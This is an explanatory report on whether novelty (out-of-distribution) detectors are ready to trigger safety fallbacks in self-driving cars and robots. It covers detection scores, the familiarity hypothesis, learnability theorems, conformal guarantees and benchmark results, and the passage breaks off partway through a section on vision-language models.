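# Whether novelty detectors are ready to guard autonomous systems in operation

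## What a novelty detector does and what guarding safety asks of it

Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots rely on machine-learned components to interpret sensor data. Engineers train these components on large collections of examples. The components tend to work well on familiar inputs, which resemble the training data, and less predictably on novel inputs, which do not. A novelty detector is software that scores how unfamiliar each input is while the system is operating and raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. Most papers call it an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, after the statistical distribution of the training data, and call familiar inputs in-distribution.

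Suppose engineers have trained a car's object classifier, which labels what the cameras detect, on cars, lorries, bicycles and pedestrians. The car then comes up behind someone riding a Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board that Thomas Dietterich (2024) uses in *AI in Open Worlds* as his example of a new object for automated cars. The classifier has no label for the board, so any label it outputs will be wrong. If it outputs "pedestrian", the software that predicts where people will go next will predict a walking pace, but the board can travel several times faster. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with a fixed list of object types, cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road because it has no class for dogs.

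### From the sensor to the fallback

The classifier's neural network turns the part of the camera image that holds the board and its rider into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the object. In one common design, the novelty detector compares those numbers with the ones the training images produced and computes a single novelty score from the comparison. If the score is above the threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The alarm triggers a fallback, which is what the system does instead of continuing as normal, such as slowing, stopping, handing over to a person or switching to a simpler controller.

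Engineers choose the threshold. A lower threshold catches more novel inputs but also raises more alarms on familiar ones. The miss rate is the share of inputs needing an alarm that don't raise one, and the false-alarm rate is the share of inputs not needing an alarm that do raise one. For a fixed detector, moving the threshold can't lower both rates at once.

A novelty detector is one kind of runtime monitor, a component that checks a learned system during operation and can reject its output. Other monitors look for contradictions, for instance between the camera and a laser scanner or between consecutive video frames. No monitor is given the right answers while a robot is working, so all of them have to infer problems from indirect signs. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) is a survey centred on this difficulty.

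Researchers give the fallback less attention than the alarm, though the alarm is useless without it. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sketches some sensible responses. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, because a nearer view may be enough to identify it. At night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is novel and looks capable of moving, the car should give it a very wide berth. Ferreira and colleagues warn that recovery from a new kind of object should not depend on getting a better estimate of what it is. Driving closer helps with a bicycle that is too far off to make out, but not with the Onewheel, because the classifier will still have no label for the board at ten metres, so the car has to rely on keeping its distance.

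### Where novelty comes from

A new kind of object is only one source of novelty. Conditions can change, as when fog or rain is heavier than the designers expected, and sensors can fail or drift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention cameras that start producing blurred images, mountings that wear and let a sensor vibrate, and a software module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. The source matters because the remedies differ. A backup sensor may compensate for a failed camera, and filtering may clean up a noisy image, but neither can supply a category that the classifier lacks. A single novelty score is not enough to identify the source.

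It also matters whether the novelty falls inside or outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the makers designed the system to work and declare it safe. A driving system's ODD might be freeways by day in good weather. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a component that reads traffic signs for a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, but a rare European sign is inside, even if it appears in only a few training images. The makers have in effect promised that the car will cope with the rare sign, yet the component may never have learned it. Likewise, if the car's ODD includes city streets, the Onewheel was inside the ODD but not covered by the training data.

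Hodge and colleagues use "OOD detection" both for detecting that a system has left its operational design domain (ODD) and for detecting situations inside the ODD that its training didn't cover. The National Academies committee wants a separate detector for each. Engineers can list many of the ways a car might leave its ODD, collect examples of each, and train a detector to recognise the boundary with help from satellite positioning and measurements of light and weather. That detector will also make mistakes where it relies on learned vision to spot fog. Nobody can write such a list for the gaps inside the ODD, because cities, hospitals and farms are what the committee calls open worlds, where new things turn up even when the system stays within its limits.

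An unfamiliar situation can still be safe. A Onewheel strapped to the roof of a parked van is as novel as one under a rider, but the car can drive past the van safely whatever label the classifier gives the Onewheel. Safety depends on the narrower category of hazardous novelty, which covers unfamiliar situations in which the system would act dangerously if left to itself. Ferreira and colleagues make this distinction and also point out that systems make dangerous mistakes on familiar inputs, which a novelty detector cannot be expected to catch.

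### Three jobs for the same alarm

Engineers use novelty alarms for three quite different jobs, and a detector can be good enough for one of them and hopeless at another.

One job of a novelty detector is to find data for retraining. The car stores images that the detector scores as novel, people review them later, and engineers add the Onewheel to the training set, retrain the classifier and adjust the path planner to suit. The National Academies committee calls this an "outer loop" and thinks any system in an open world needs one. None of this is urgent, because missing a Onewheel loses only one training image, with others probably to come, and a false alarm takes only a few seconds of somebody's attention.

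A novelty detector can also warn a human, such as a driver, a remote operator or the team that maintains a fleet. The requirements depend on who receives the warning. A maintenance team can work from weekly counts of warnings, but a driver needs enough time to look up, understand the scene and take over, and will stop paying attention to warnings that are usually wrong.

The remaining job is to trigger a fallback that safety depends on. Here the alarm changes what the machine does, with no person to discard the false ones. If the detector misses a novel input, the car acts on a wrong label, and if it raises a false alarm, the car brakes, swerves or stops in traffic for no reason. In this report, being ready to guard an autonomous system means being ready for this job.

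Distinguishing between these jobs resolves some apparent contradictions. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) calls AI methods for anomaly detection "mature" while discussing counts of anomalies and near misses as performance indicators. These counts help the organisation behind a system notice new ways of failing before anyone gets hurt. In the same talk, he says that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. A detector that finds most of the new things on the road over a month may be excellent for the maintenance team, but we can infer little from that about whether it will catch the next one within two seconds.

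### What "ready" would have to mean

"Ready" is too vague to test as it stands. Hodge and colleagues complain about requirements of the form "a robust OOD detector" and ask for numbers instead, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated rate of detection. That is a good start, but it covers only part of what a fallback needs. For a given system in a given place of use, readiness comes down to five claims, each of which somebody could show to be false:

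1. The detector catches hazardous novelty. Its miss rate has to be low on the unfamiliar situations in which the system would otherwise act dangerously. A low average over everything unfamiliar will not do, because harmless oddities may dominate the average.
2. It catches hazardous novelty in time. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in 3.6 seconds, and the sensing, the scoring, the decision and the braking all have to fit into that.
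3. It rarely raises false alarms. A camera that takes ten frames a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if the detector judged every frame separately, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would mean 36 needless alarms an hour.
4. The alarm leads to a fallback that lowers risk. Stopping is safe for a robot in an empty warehouse and may not be for a car in the fast lane.
5. Evidence shows that the first four claims hold in the place of use, and not merely in the laboratory.

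Most published results bear on the first and third claims, and only indirectly. Papers usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many also report FPR95, the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the novel test inputs. Neither measures timing or fallbacks. For that, researchers need a closed-loop test, in which the alarm changes what the system does and they count the collisions or failures that follow.

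The fallback claim is harder to meet than it looks, because a system can easily satisfy the first claim by reacting strongly to everything. Ferreira and colleagues consider an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for another moving vehicle. A laser scanner detects an object but does not distinguish between the two. A car that stopped for every object would be very cautious but hardly usable. The problem is worse with a novelty alarm, because by definition the system cannot identify what it has detected.

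Evidence of safety is harder still to gather. It is usually presented in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a novelty detector, the evidence would have to include tests on novel inputs. The National Academies committee finds collecting these inputs paradoxical, because engineers will usually want to train on any they find, and then the inputs are no longer novel. Engineers can hold some back for testing, but the resulting error rate is valid only if those inputs are a representative sample of future novel ones. The committee says nobody can test this assumption before deployment.

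### The dispute

The case against readiness starts with the limits of benchmarks. Good results show that a detector can separate one collection of images from another, but not that it can separate dangerous situations from safe ones on a particular road, or that anything useful happens afterwards. The National Academies committee, whose account of the field runs to the end of 2024, found few public data sets for safety-critical applications of any kind. It wants new ones for novelty detection, with the task divided into scenarios and the severity of possible harm stated for each. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired the committee, says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, while safety engineers would like errors of one in a billion.

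Defenders of novelty detectors can accept all of this and still object that the test is wrong, because no single component has to reach one in a billion. The National Academies committee itself describes the engineer's task as building a system that meets the target even though its learned parts cannot, for example by adding radar and laser sensors that work when the camera fails. An imperfect detector could be another such safeguard. Detectors are also improving. Dietterich judged in 2024 that existing methods performed poorly with deep learning, but he credits vision foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on very broad collections of images, with major improvements. He reasons that a network trained on nearly everything will have the features it needs to represent a Onewheel as something distinct, even if no Onewheel was in the training data.

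I think defenders of novelty detectors are right that an imperfect detector can reduce risk, and we can work out the conditions for this with simple arithmetic.

 Suppose that hazardous novelty arises *h* times an hour and would each time end in a crash, that the detector misses a share *m* of these cases, and that the fallback prevents the crash with probability *r* when the alarm does sound. Suppose also that there are *f* false alarms an hour, each of which causes a crash of its own with probability *c*. The detector then lowers the number of crashes only if

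*h*(1 − *m*)*r* > *fc*.

In an invented example, hazardous novelty arises once in 10,000 hours, the detector catches 80% of it, and the fallback works nine times in ten. Over 100,000 hours, the detector prevents 7.2 of 10 crashes, a large benefit despite the misses. But if it also raises one false alarm an hour, the car makes 100,000 needless manoeuvres. If more than about one in 14,000 of these causes a crash, the detector causes more crashes than it prevents. Because hazardous novelty is much rarer than ordinary driving, false alarms and the fallback can determine whether the detector improves safety, even when its miss rate seems acceptable.

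A detector can also reduce risk without making a system safe enough to rely on. In the example, 2.8 crashes per 100,000 hours remain even if false alarms do no harm. In an illustration about a lorry on a freeway, Dietterich sets the acceptable risk of death at one in 100 million hours. Not every crash kills, and the example's figures are made up, but the gap shows why the case for adding a novelty detector to a car does not yet justify letting the car drive where only the detector keeps it safe.

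## How detectors score novelty and what theory can guarantee

On the way to a label, an object classifier computes several quantities that a novelty detector can reuse. Take the part of the camera image that holds the Onewheel and its rider, and call it *x*. From *x* the network computes its internal representation *z*, in which each entry *z*ⱼ is the activation of one learned feature. One feature might respond to spokes and another to a pair of legs. For each class *k*, such as "pedestrian" or "car", the network multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds them up. The total is the logit of that class:

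ℓₖ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼₖ *z*ⱼ

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ)

In the formulas that follow, a higher score *A*(*x*) means a more novel input.

### The main scores

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. If no class gets a high probability, the input counts as novel:

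*A*(*x*) = 1 − maxₖ *p*ₖ

The maximum logit score skips the softmax and uses the largest logit directly:

*A*(*x*) = −maxₖ ℓₖ

The energy score uses all the logits, though the largest ones dominate the sum:

*A*(*x*) = −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

These scores require almost no extra computation because the classifier has already produced the logits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that one of these scores, the maximum softmax probability, remains competitive with much more elaborate methods.

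Distance scores work on *z* instead. For the Mahalanobis distance, engineers run the training images through the network, average the representations within each class to get a centre μₖ, and estimate a covariance matrix *S*, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest centre, rescaled by that variation:

*A*(*x*) = minₖ (*z* − μₖ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − μₖ)

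If the features are uncorrelated, a gap of 2 in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 16 to the score, while the same gap in a feature with a standard deviation of 4 adds only 0.25.

Nearest-neighbour methods do without class centres and measure the distance to the closest training example *z*ᵢ, or the average distance to the closest few:

*A*(*x*) = minᵢ ‖*z* − *z*ᵢ‖

A variant called the local outlier factor divides a point's distance to its neighbours by those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours, so the same gap raises the novelty score more in a crowded region than in a sparse one.

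Reconstruction error needs a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses the image and then tries to rebuild it as *x̂*:

*A*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖

A network trained to rebuild familiar images should do badly on novel ones. Dietterich traces the use of this idea in self-driving to the NavLab van of the early 1990s, whose network predicted a steering angle and also tried to reproduce the camera image. A poor reproduction suggested that the steering angle was untrustworthy. The method is delicate with modern deep networks, because an autoencoder with too much capacity learns to compress images in general and rebuilds novel ones well too. Dietterich remarks that very few people can get it to work.

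### A confident score on a novel input

Suppose a classifier has three classes and produces the logits below. The numbers are invented, but a real detector would do the same arithmetic.

| Image | Logits: pedestrian, cyclist, car | Highest probability | Highest logit | Log of summed exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian wheeling a bicycle (familiar) | 8, 7, 1 | 0.73 | 8 | 8.3 |
| Onewheel rider, far off (novel) | 6, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 6 | 6.0 |
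| Onewheel rider, close up (novel) | 9, 3, 0 | 0.997 | 9 | 9.0 |

For the distant rider, the exponentials are about 403, 2.7 and 1, so "pedestrian" gets 403/407, or 99%. A detector that raises an alarm whenever the highest probability falls below 0.9 would miss both riders but flag the familiar pedestrian. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 106, 101 and 100 would also give 99%. The highest probability measures how strongly the classifier favors one known label over the others. Dietterich's lecture series *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021) accordingly lists ambiguous inputs and inputs from unseen classes as separate threats to a classifier.

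The maximum logit does better on the distant rider. If the detector raises an alarm for any value below 7, it catches the rider and lets the familiar pedestrian through. The energy score gives the same result. All three scores fail on the close-up rider, because no threshold catches this rider without also raising an alarm for the pedestrian with the bicycle. The rider's head, torso and two legs are in plain view, and these are most of what the classifier needs to label someone a "pedestrian".

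### Missing familiar features

Distance scores measure how far an input lies from the training data, and they work well on ordinary tables of measurements. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) illustrates this with a data set of iris flowers. In petal and sepal measurements, one of the three species is an obvious outlier from the other two because its petals are much shorter.

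Dietterich and Guyer trained a deep network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and examined how it represented images from the other four. Training had pushed the six known classes outward into separate clusters in the representation space. Most of the novel images fell in the middle, between the clusters, but some overlapped them. Novel images also activated fewer features, with about six exceeding an activation of 1 on average, compared with about ten for images of known classes.

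The familiarity hypothesis says that logit-based detectors succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. On this account, a network that has never trained on elephants gives an elephant a high novelty score because its head fails to activate the features of known animals, not because it has a trunk and tusks. Dietterich illustrates the problem this creates with a winged elephant. If "elephant" is a known class, the winged elephant still activates all the usual elephant features, so the elephant logit stays high and the wings make no difference.

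To test the hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer needed to know which features respond to an object and which to its background. They used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which annotators have outlined each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven, including cats, buses and sofas. They then heavily blurred the object in each picture, left the background sharp, and compared each feature's activation before and after. If the activation fell, they called the feature a presence feature, because it must have been responding to something on the object.

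Sorting the features this way made it possible to identify which ones had lowered the maximum logit of any novel image. In the image with the strongest novelty signal, missing presence features with positive weights accounted for 6.2 of a total drop of about 7.5. Across all 857 novel images, these features explained virtually all the variation in the score.

A trunk could instead have lowered the "dog" logit by activating features that count against "dog", which would have been detection of something new. Dietterich and Guyer measured this effect separately and found that it contributed almost nothing. Their method misses features that respond only to outlines, because blurring leaves the object's outline intact. Dietterich has since reported similar results for vision transformers, a different family of networks, so the finding does not seem specific to one architecture.

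If the hypothesis is right, distance scores should also do worse than the maximum logit. The Mahalanobis distance weights every feature according to how much it varies, whereas each logit uses only the features that matter for its class. On CIFAR-10, Dietterich and Guyer found AUROCs of 0.88 for the maximum logit and 0.60 for the Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, they found 0.76 and 0.54. In another experiment that Dietterich reports, with 80 classes of CIFAR-100 known and 20 novel, the maximum logit scored 0.72. The local outlier factor scored 0.44 on the network's features and the isolation forest, another outlier detector, scored 0.51, both about as good as guessing.

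Even the better score, the maximum logit, misses many novel images. Dietterich puts its AUROC at between 0.73 and 0.91, depending on the data. At 0.73, a randomly chosen novel image gets a lower novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one about one time in four, and at 0.91 about one time in eleven.

Some of the resulting errors are easy to foresee for a car. A pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van shows fewer familiar features and may set off a false alarm. Dietterich and Guyer used blurring as a stand-in for this kind of occlusion, and the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54 when they compared blurred familiar objects with sharp novel ones. A familiar object can also mask a novel one beside it, because the familiar object alone is enough to keep the maximum logit high. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately. This helps with a stray dog next to a parked car,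 but less with the Onewheel, where a familiar human body is part of the novel object. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the general pattern, in which a network confidently mistakes a novel category for a similar known one, the "familiarity trap".

### Why better scores may not be enough

Li and colleagues think the problem lies in what a classifier learns, not just in the choice of formula. A classifier learns to separate its training classes from one another, but training doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54.

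Li and colleagues built what they call an oracle to find out how much of the error any score could remove. They took the features of networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from novel images, using examples of both. A real detector can't be trained on the novelty it will later face. The oracle still made mistakes on the harder data sets, and Li and colleagues call these mistakes irreducible because the features of some novel images look just like those of familiar ones. That claim is a little strong, since a linear classifier on the last layer is only a proxy for the best possible detector. A more flexible classifier, or one with access to earlier layers, might recover some of the lost information.

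Li and colleagues also found a problem with features that is harder to solve. The network has often learned a feature that would reveal the novel images, but hundreds of unhelpful features obscure it. When they kept only the most useful directions in the feature space, the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten percentage points of AUROC on average. But they needed the novel images to choose those directions, and the best choice for one collection of novel images made detection worse on others. An engineer who doesn't know what novelty to expect therefore cannot choose the directions in advance.

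Scores based on logits are also limited because an uncertain label doesn't necessarily mean a novel input. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the classifier is rightly unsure how to label them. When Li and colleagues compared these familiar photographs with novel ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, many novel images get confident labels. Across 14 networks, logit-based scores missed more than 60% of novel images on average when the threshold let 95% of familiar images through.

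Several popular fixes have the same problem. One is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of novelty. But as familiar training data accumulate, the networks converge on the same answers, and this can happen for novel inputs too. Another is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues added one to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, and trained it on cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked on bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

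### Why likelihood does not settle it

A generative model learns the probability density *p*(*x*) of its training images, so a detector could raise an alarm when an image's density is low. But researchers have found that these models can assign higher likelihoods to novel images than to familiar ones.

Part of the explanation is that a point can have a high density without being typical. In a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with 1,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, where it is about *e*⁵⁰⁰ times that at a typical sample. Yet almost every sample lies about 32 units from the centre, because small deviations in a thousand directions add up. Similarly, a model of street scenes may assign a high likelihood to a flat grey image, although no street looks like that.

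Li and colleagues add a more basic objection. By Bayes' rule, whether an input is novel depends on the ratio *p*(*x* | novel)/*p*(*x*), and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and novel ones a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data scores inputs by their distance from 0, the most likely value, and achieves an AUROC of 0.86. A very poor model, centred far to the left of all the data, gives larger values higher novelty scores and achieves 0.92, but only because the novel inputs happen to lie on the right. If they were centred on −2 instead, the poor model would do far worse than chance, and an engineer could not have foreseen this from the familiar data.

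### When detection can be learned

These are failures of particular methods, and a better method might avoid them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked what any method could achieve. They worked within the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which studies when a finite sample is enough to learn from. For a detector *h*, let *R*ᵢₙ(*h*) be its error on familiar inputs, *R*ₒᵤₜ(*h*) its error on novel ones, and α the share of inputs that are novel. Its overall error is then

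*R*(*h*) = (1 − α)*R*ᵢₙ(*h*) + α*R*ₒᵤₜ(*h*).

Each possible world has its own familiar and novel inputs. Detection is learnable over a set of these worlds if a single training procedure, given enough familiar examples and no novel ones, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in every world in the set.

Ordinary classification is learnable in this sense whatever the world is like, as long as the models are not too flexible. But *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the work, proves that no detection procedure succeeds across all possible worlds, except in trivial cases. The obstacle is overlap between familiar and unknown things. For example, from some angles a cyclist and the rider of an unknown machine look identical to the camera. Raising an alarm for that view causes false alarms, and staying silent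 causes misses. The best compromise depends on how common the unknown machine is, and familiar examples contain no information about that.

Ruling out overlap between familiar and novel inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable either. Fang and colleagues show that for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this offers little practical assurance.

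In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) used a weaker requirement for learnability. They let the amount of training data depend on the world, with no fixed limit, and put no restriction on the models. Detection was still not learnable, even when familiar and novel inputs did not overlap. For example, a thousand training examples might be scattered along a line between 0 and 1. In one world, familiar inputs fill the whole stretch. In another, they leave tiny gaps that contain the novel inputs. The same thousand examples fit both worlds, so a detector cannot determine from them whether an input in a gap is familiar or novel.

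Garov and Chaudhuri also show that the problem is solvable if every novel input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and raise an alarm for everything else, which is the nearest-neighbour score with its threshold at τ. This simple method gives safety engineers the guarantee they want, because it never misses a novel input and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as the training set grows.

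Detecting novelty by distance works only if novel inputs lie far from the training data. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks placed dogs among the cats, so distance could not separate them. A detector also needs enough training examples to cover the space. Covering a region ten times as wide as τ in each of ten dimensions takes billions of examples, and image networks use hundreds of dimensions. Real data usually occupy only a small part of that space, which reduces the number needed, but the size of the reduction has to be measured.

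The impossibility theorems concern the worst case, which a road need not be, so they do not prove that detectors fail in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data, or at least the benchmarks, have convenient properties. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, and they conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Anyone who claims that a detector will catch novelty therefore needs a reason to think that the novelty where it is used has such convenient properties.

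### What a guarantee can cover

False alarms are easier to bound than misses, because engineers have plenty of familiar data. Conformal methods are statistical techniques that do this for any novelty score, however bad. Engineers set aside *n* familiar inputs that played no part in training and compute their scores. For a new input, the detector counts how many of the *n* scores are at least as high as the new one and computes

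*p* = (1 + count)/(*n* + 1).

The detector raises an alarm if *p* is at or below a chosen limit ε. Suppose the new input is exchangeable with the ones set aside, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Then its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the probability of a false alarm is at most ε. With 999 inputs set aside and ε at 1%, the detector raises an alarm only when the new score is among the ten highest of the thousand.

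Inputs set aside in summer are not exchangeable with those from the first snowy morning, so the false-alarm rate can then rise well above ε. Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable either, so false alarms may arrive in bursts even if their average rate is right. A stricter limit also requires more data. To promise no more than one false alarm in an hour's 36,000 frames, engineers must set aside at least 35,999 inputs. With fewer, the detector can never raise an alarm.

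The guarantee does not limit how many novel inputs the detector misses. A detector that ignored the camera and raised an alarm at random 1% of the time would also satisfy it. The close-up Onewheel rider, whose logits look like a pedestrian's, gets an unremarkable *p* and raises no alarm. More generally, Dietterich notes that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and that a system's error can be arbitrarily large if it operates in a region the training data covered poorly.

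Engineers need some information about the novel inputs to guarantee a limit on how many a detector misses. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues note in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* that no algorithm can guarantee its detection rate under general assumptions. A guarantee becomes possible if engineers have a clean collection of only familiar inputs and an unlabelled collection from operation that also contains some novel ones. They must also know the share α of novel inputs in the unlabelled collection, or at least an upper limit on it.

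Engineers can estimate by subtraction how many novel inputs a detector catches. Suppose that 2% of the clean inputs and 9.8% of the mixed inputs score above a threshold, and that the novel fraction of the mixed inputs, α, is 10%. The familiar 90% of the mixed inputs contribute 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8 percentage points. The remaining 8 points must come from the novel 10%, so the detector catches 80% of the novel inputs at that threshold. This calculation doesn't require anyone to label the novel inputs. If the engineers overestimate α as 20%, the same calculation gives 41%, which is too low and therefore the safer error. With finite samples, they also have to allow for chance variation in the measured percentages.

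Besides the value of α, this guarantee on misses requires that the draws be independent, that the familiar inputs in both collections come from the same distribution, and that future novel inputs resemble the novel ones already in the mixed collection. The last condition is reasonable for a laboratory that sorts insects from the same streams every year, where the unknown species keep turning up, but much less so for the first appearance of a new vehicle. The detection rate is also hard to estimate when novel inputs are rare. If only one input in 10,000 is novel, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured alarm rate is enough to move the estimated detection rate from 0% to 100%.

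### Can anyone prove safety in an open world?

Dietterich has argued that no one can prove a system safe in an open world, because the proof would require the system to quantify perfectly its uncertainty about things outside its training. To do that, the system would need features that distinguish unknown objects from known ones, and no one can guarantee such features for objects that do not exist yet. The learnability results support this last claim.

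The argument is weaker where it assumes that safety requires recognizing objects. Suppose a delivery robot stops short of anything its laser scanner detects. An engineer might prove that this robot never drives into an obstacle, assuming that every solid object reflects the laser, the brakes work, and nothing unidentified approaches faster than a stated speed. The proof covers a Onewheel that the robot cannot identify, as long as the Onewheel stays within that speed. Such proofs are possible in an open world, but they hold only under their assumptions, and they require the robot to stop often.

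The natural reply to Dietterich is therefore that engineers should state their assumptions and work to narrow them. He accepts this, and has proposed measuring progress by how far the assumptions narrow. An unconditional proof remains impossible, but safety engineers have little use for one, since proofs about bridges and aircraft also rest on assumptions about loads and weather.

A novelty detector relies on the assumption that future hazards will be separable from familiar objects in the feature space of a particular network, and engineers cannot confirm this by measuring today's objects. An assumption about how fast road users move is easier to check, because engineers can measure their speeds, leave a margin, and revise the figure when a faster machine comes on the market.

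Foundation models make that assumption more plausible because their training is much broader. Dietterich and Guyer saw this effect on a small scale when they trained a network on 80 extra classes alongside its ten known ones. The AUROC of the maximum logit on a further ten novel classes rose from 0.76 to 0.89. The Mahalanobis distance made poor use of the richer features, so its AUROC barely improved and stayed below 0.6.

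Li and colleagues tested much larger models and found the same trend, but the improvement was slow. On a hard set of novel images, even the largest model, a version of the vision model DINOv2, left the oracle with an error of more than 5%, and real detectors did worse. Broader training shrinks the set of objects that a network cannot tell apart, but it does not reveal which ones remain or how often a car will meet them.

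## What benchmark scores measure

Researchers usually test how well a detector separates familiar from novel inputs using collections of photographs. They treat one collection as familiar and train a classifier on its training images. Then they mix the test images from that collection with photographs from other collections, which they label novel, and have the detector score every image. AUROC and FPR95 summarise how well the scores separate the two groups.

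### The usual protocol

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of test images. They set up a common benchmark with fixed collections and a public leaderboard. In its largest version, the familiar collection is ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and was also used by Li and colleagues. The classifier trains on 1.2 million of its images, and the detector must distinguish another 45,000 from the images in five novel collections.

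Two of the five form the "near" group: SSB-hard, with 49,000 photographs in 980 categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 photographs in 64 categories. The "far" group consists of plants from the nature website iNaturalist, pictures of textures, and the general collection OpenImage-O. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) explains "near" as similar in meaning to the familiar classes and "far" as very different in content. This distinction works for small benchmarks, where the far images may be handwritten digits. But ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that Zhang and colleagues could not divide the collections by meaning, so they put the ones on which detectors did badly into the near group. Scores on the near group are therefore low partly by definition, and the division between near and far is unrelated to danger.

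Papers use the name FPR95 for two different numbers. Zhang and colleagues report the false-alarm rate described earlier, with the threshold set on the novel images. Many other papers set the threshold so that 95% of the familiar images pass, then report the share of novel images that raise no alarm, which is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The second number is more useful to engineers, because they can set its threshold with familiar images alone.

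### Current scores

ASH was the best of about 40 methods on ImageNet-1K in 2023. It deletes most of the activations in a late layer of the network before computing a score. With a classifier trained on deliberately altered images, it reached an AUROC of 0.822 on the near group.

Many newer detectors use a vision-language model, usually OpenAI's CLIP. Such a model is trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and a matching text similar representations. The simplest CLIP detector compares a picture with the names of the thousand familiar classes and raises an alarm if none fits well. A better one, NegLabel, adds about 10,000 other words from a lexical database and raises an alarm if the picture fits those words better than the familiar names.

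*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the representation of a word is a poor substitute for a typical picture of the thing it names. The paper's detector takes its initial reference points from words and adjusts them as test images come in, using those images that NegLabel scores as clearly familiar or clearly novel. The table gives AUROCs on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark.

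| Detector | Near group | Far group |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, ordinary classifier | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ASH, classifier trained on altered images | 0.822 | 0.961 |
| CLIP with familiar class names only | 0.601 | 0.848 |
| CLIP with 10,000 other words (NegLabel) | 0.752 | 0.949 |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | 0.858 | 0.977 |

Other recent results fall between these values. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 0.754 and 0.965 for its NegLabel version, and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 0.842 on NINCO alone.

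The best detectors almost always give novel images in the far group higher novelty scores than familiar images. In the near group, even the detector of Hu and colleagues scores a randomly chosen novel image below a randomly chosen familiar one about one time in seven. When its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, it misses 53% of the novel images in the near group and 13% of those in the far group.

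The benchmark also suits this detector unusually well. The detector learns from the unlabelled images it is scoring, and a benchmark supplies thousands of novel images from the same few collections. In a car that encountered a novel object once a week, the detector would have almost no novel images to learn from. Most of the images it flagged as novel would be false alarms, and it would adjust its criteria for novelty to fit them.

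### Novel to the classifier, familiar to the network

Many classes that benchmarks label novel are ordinary animals, plants and household objects. If a network was trained on captioned pictures from across the web, its training data probably included them. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Remains OOD?* that the underlying model can recognise a class that is missing from the classifier's list.

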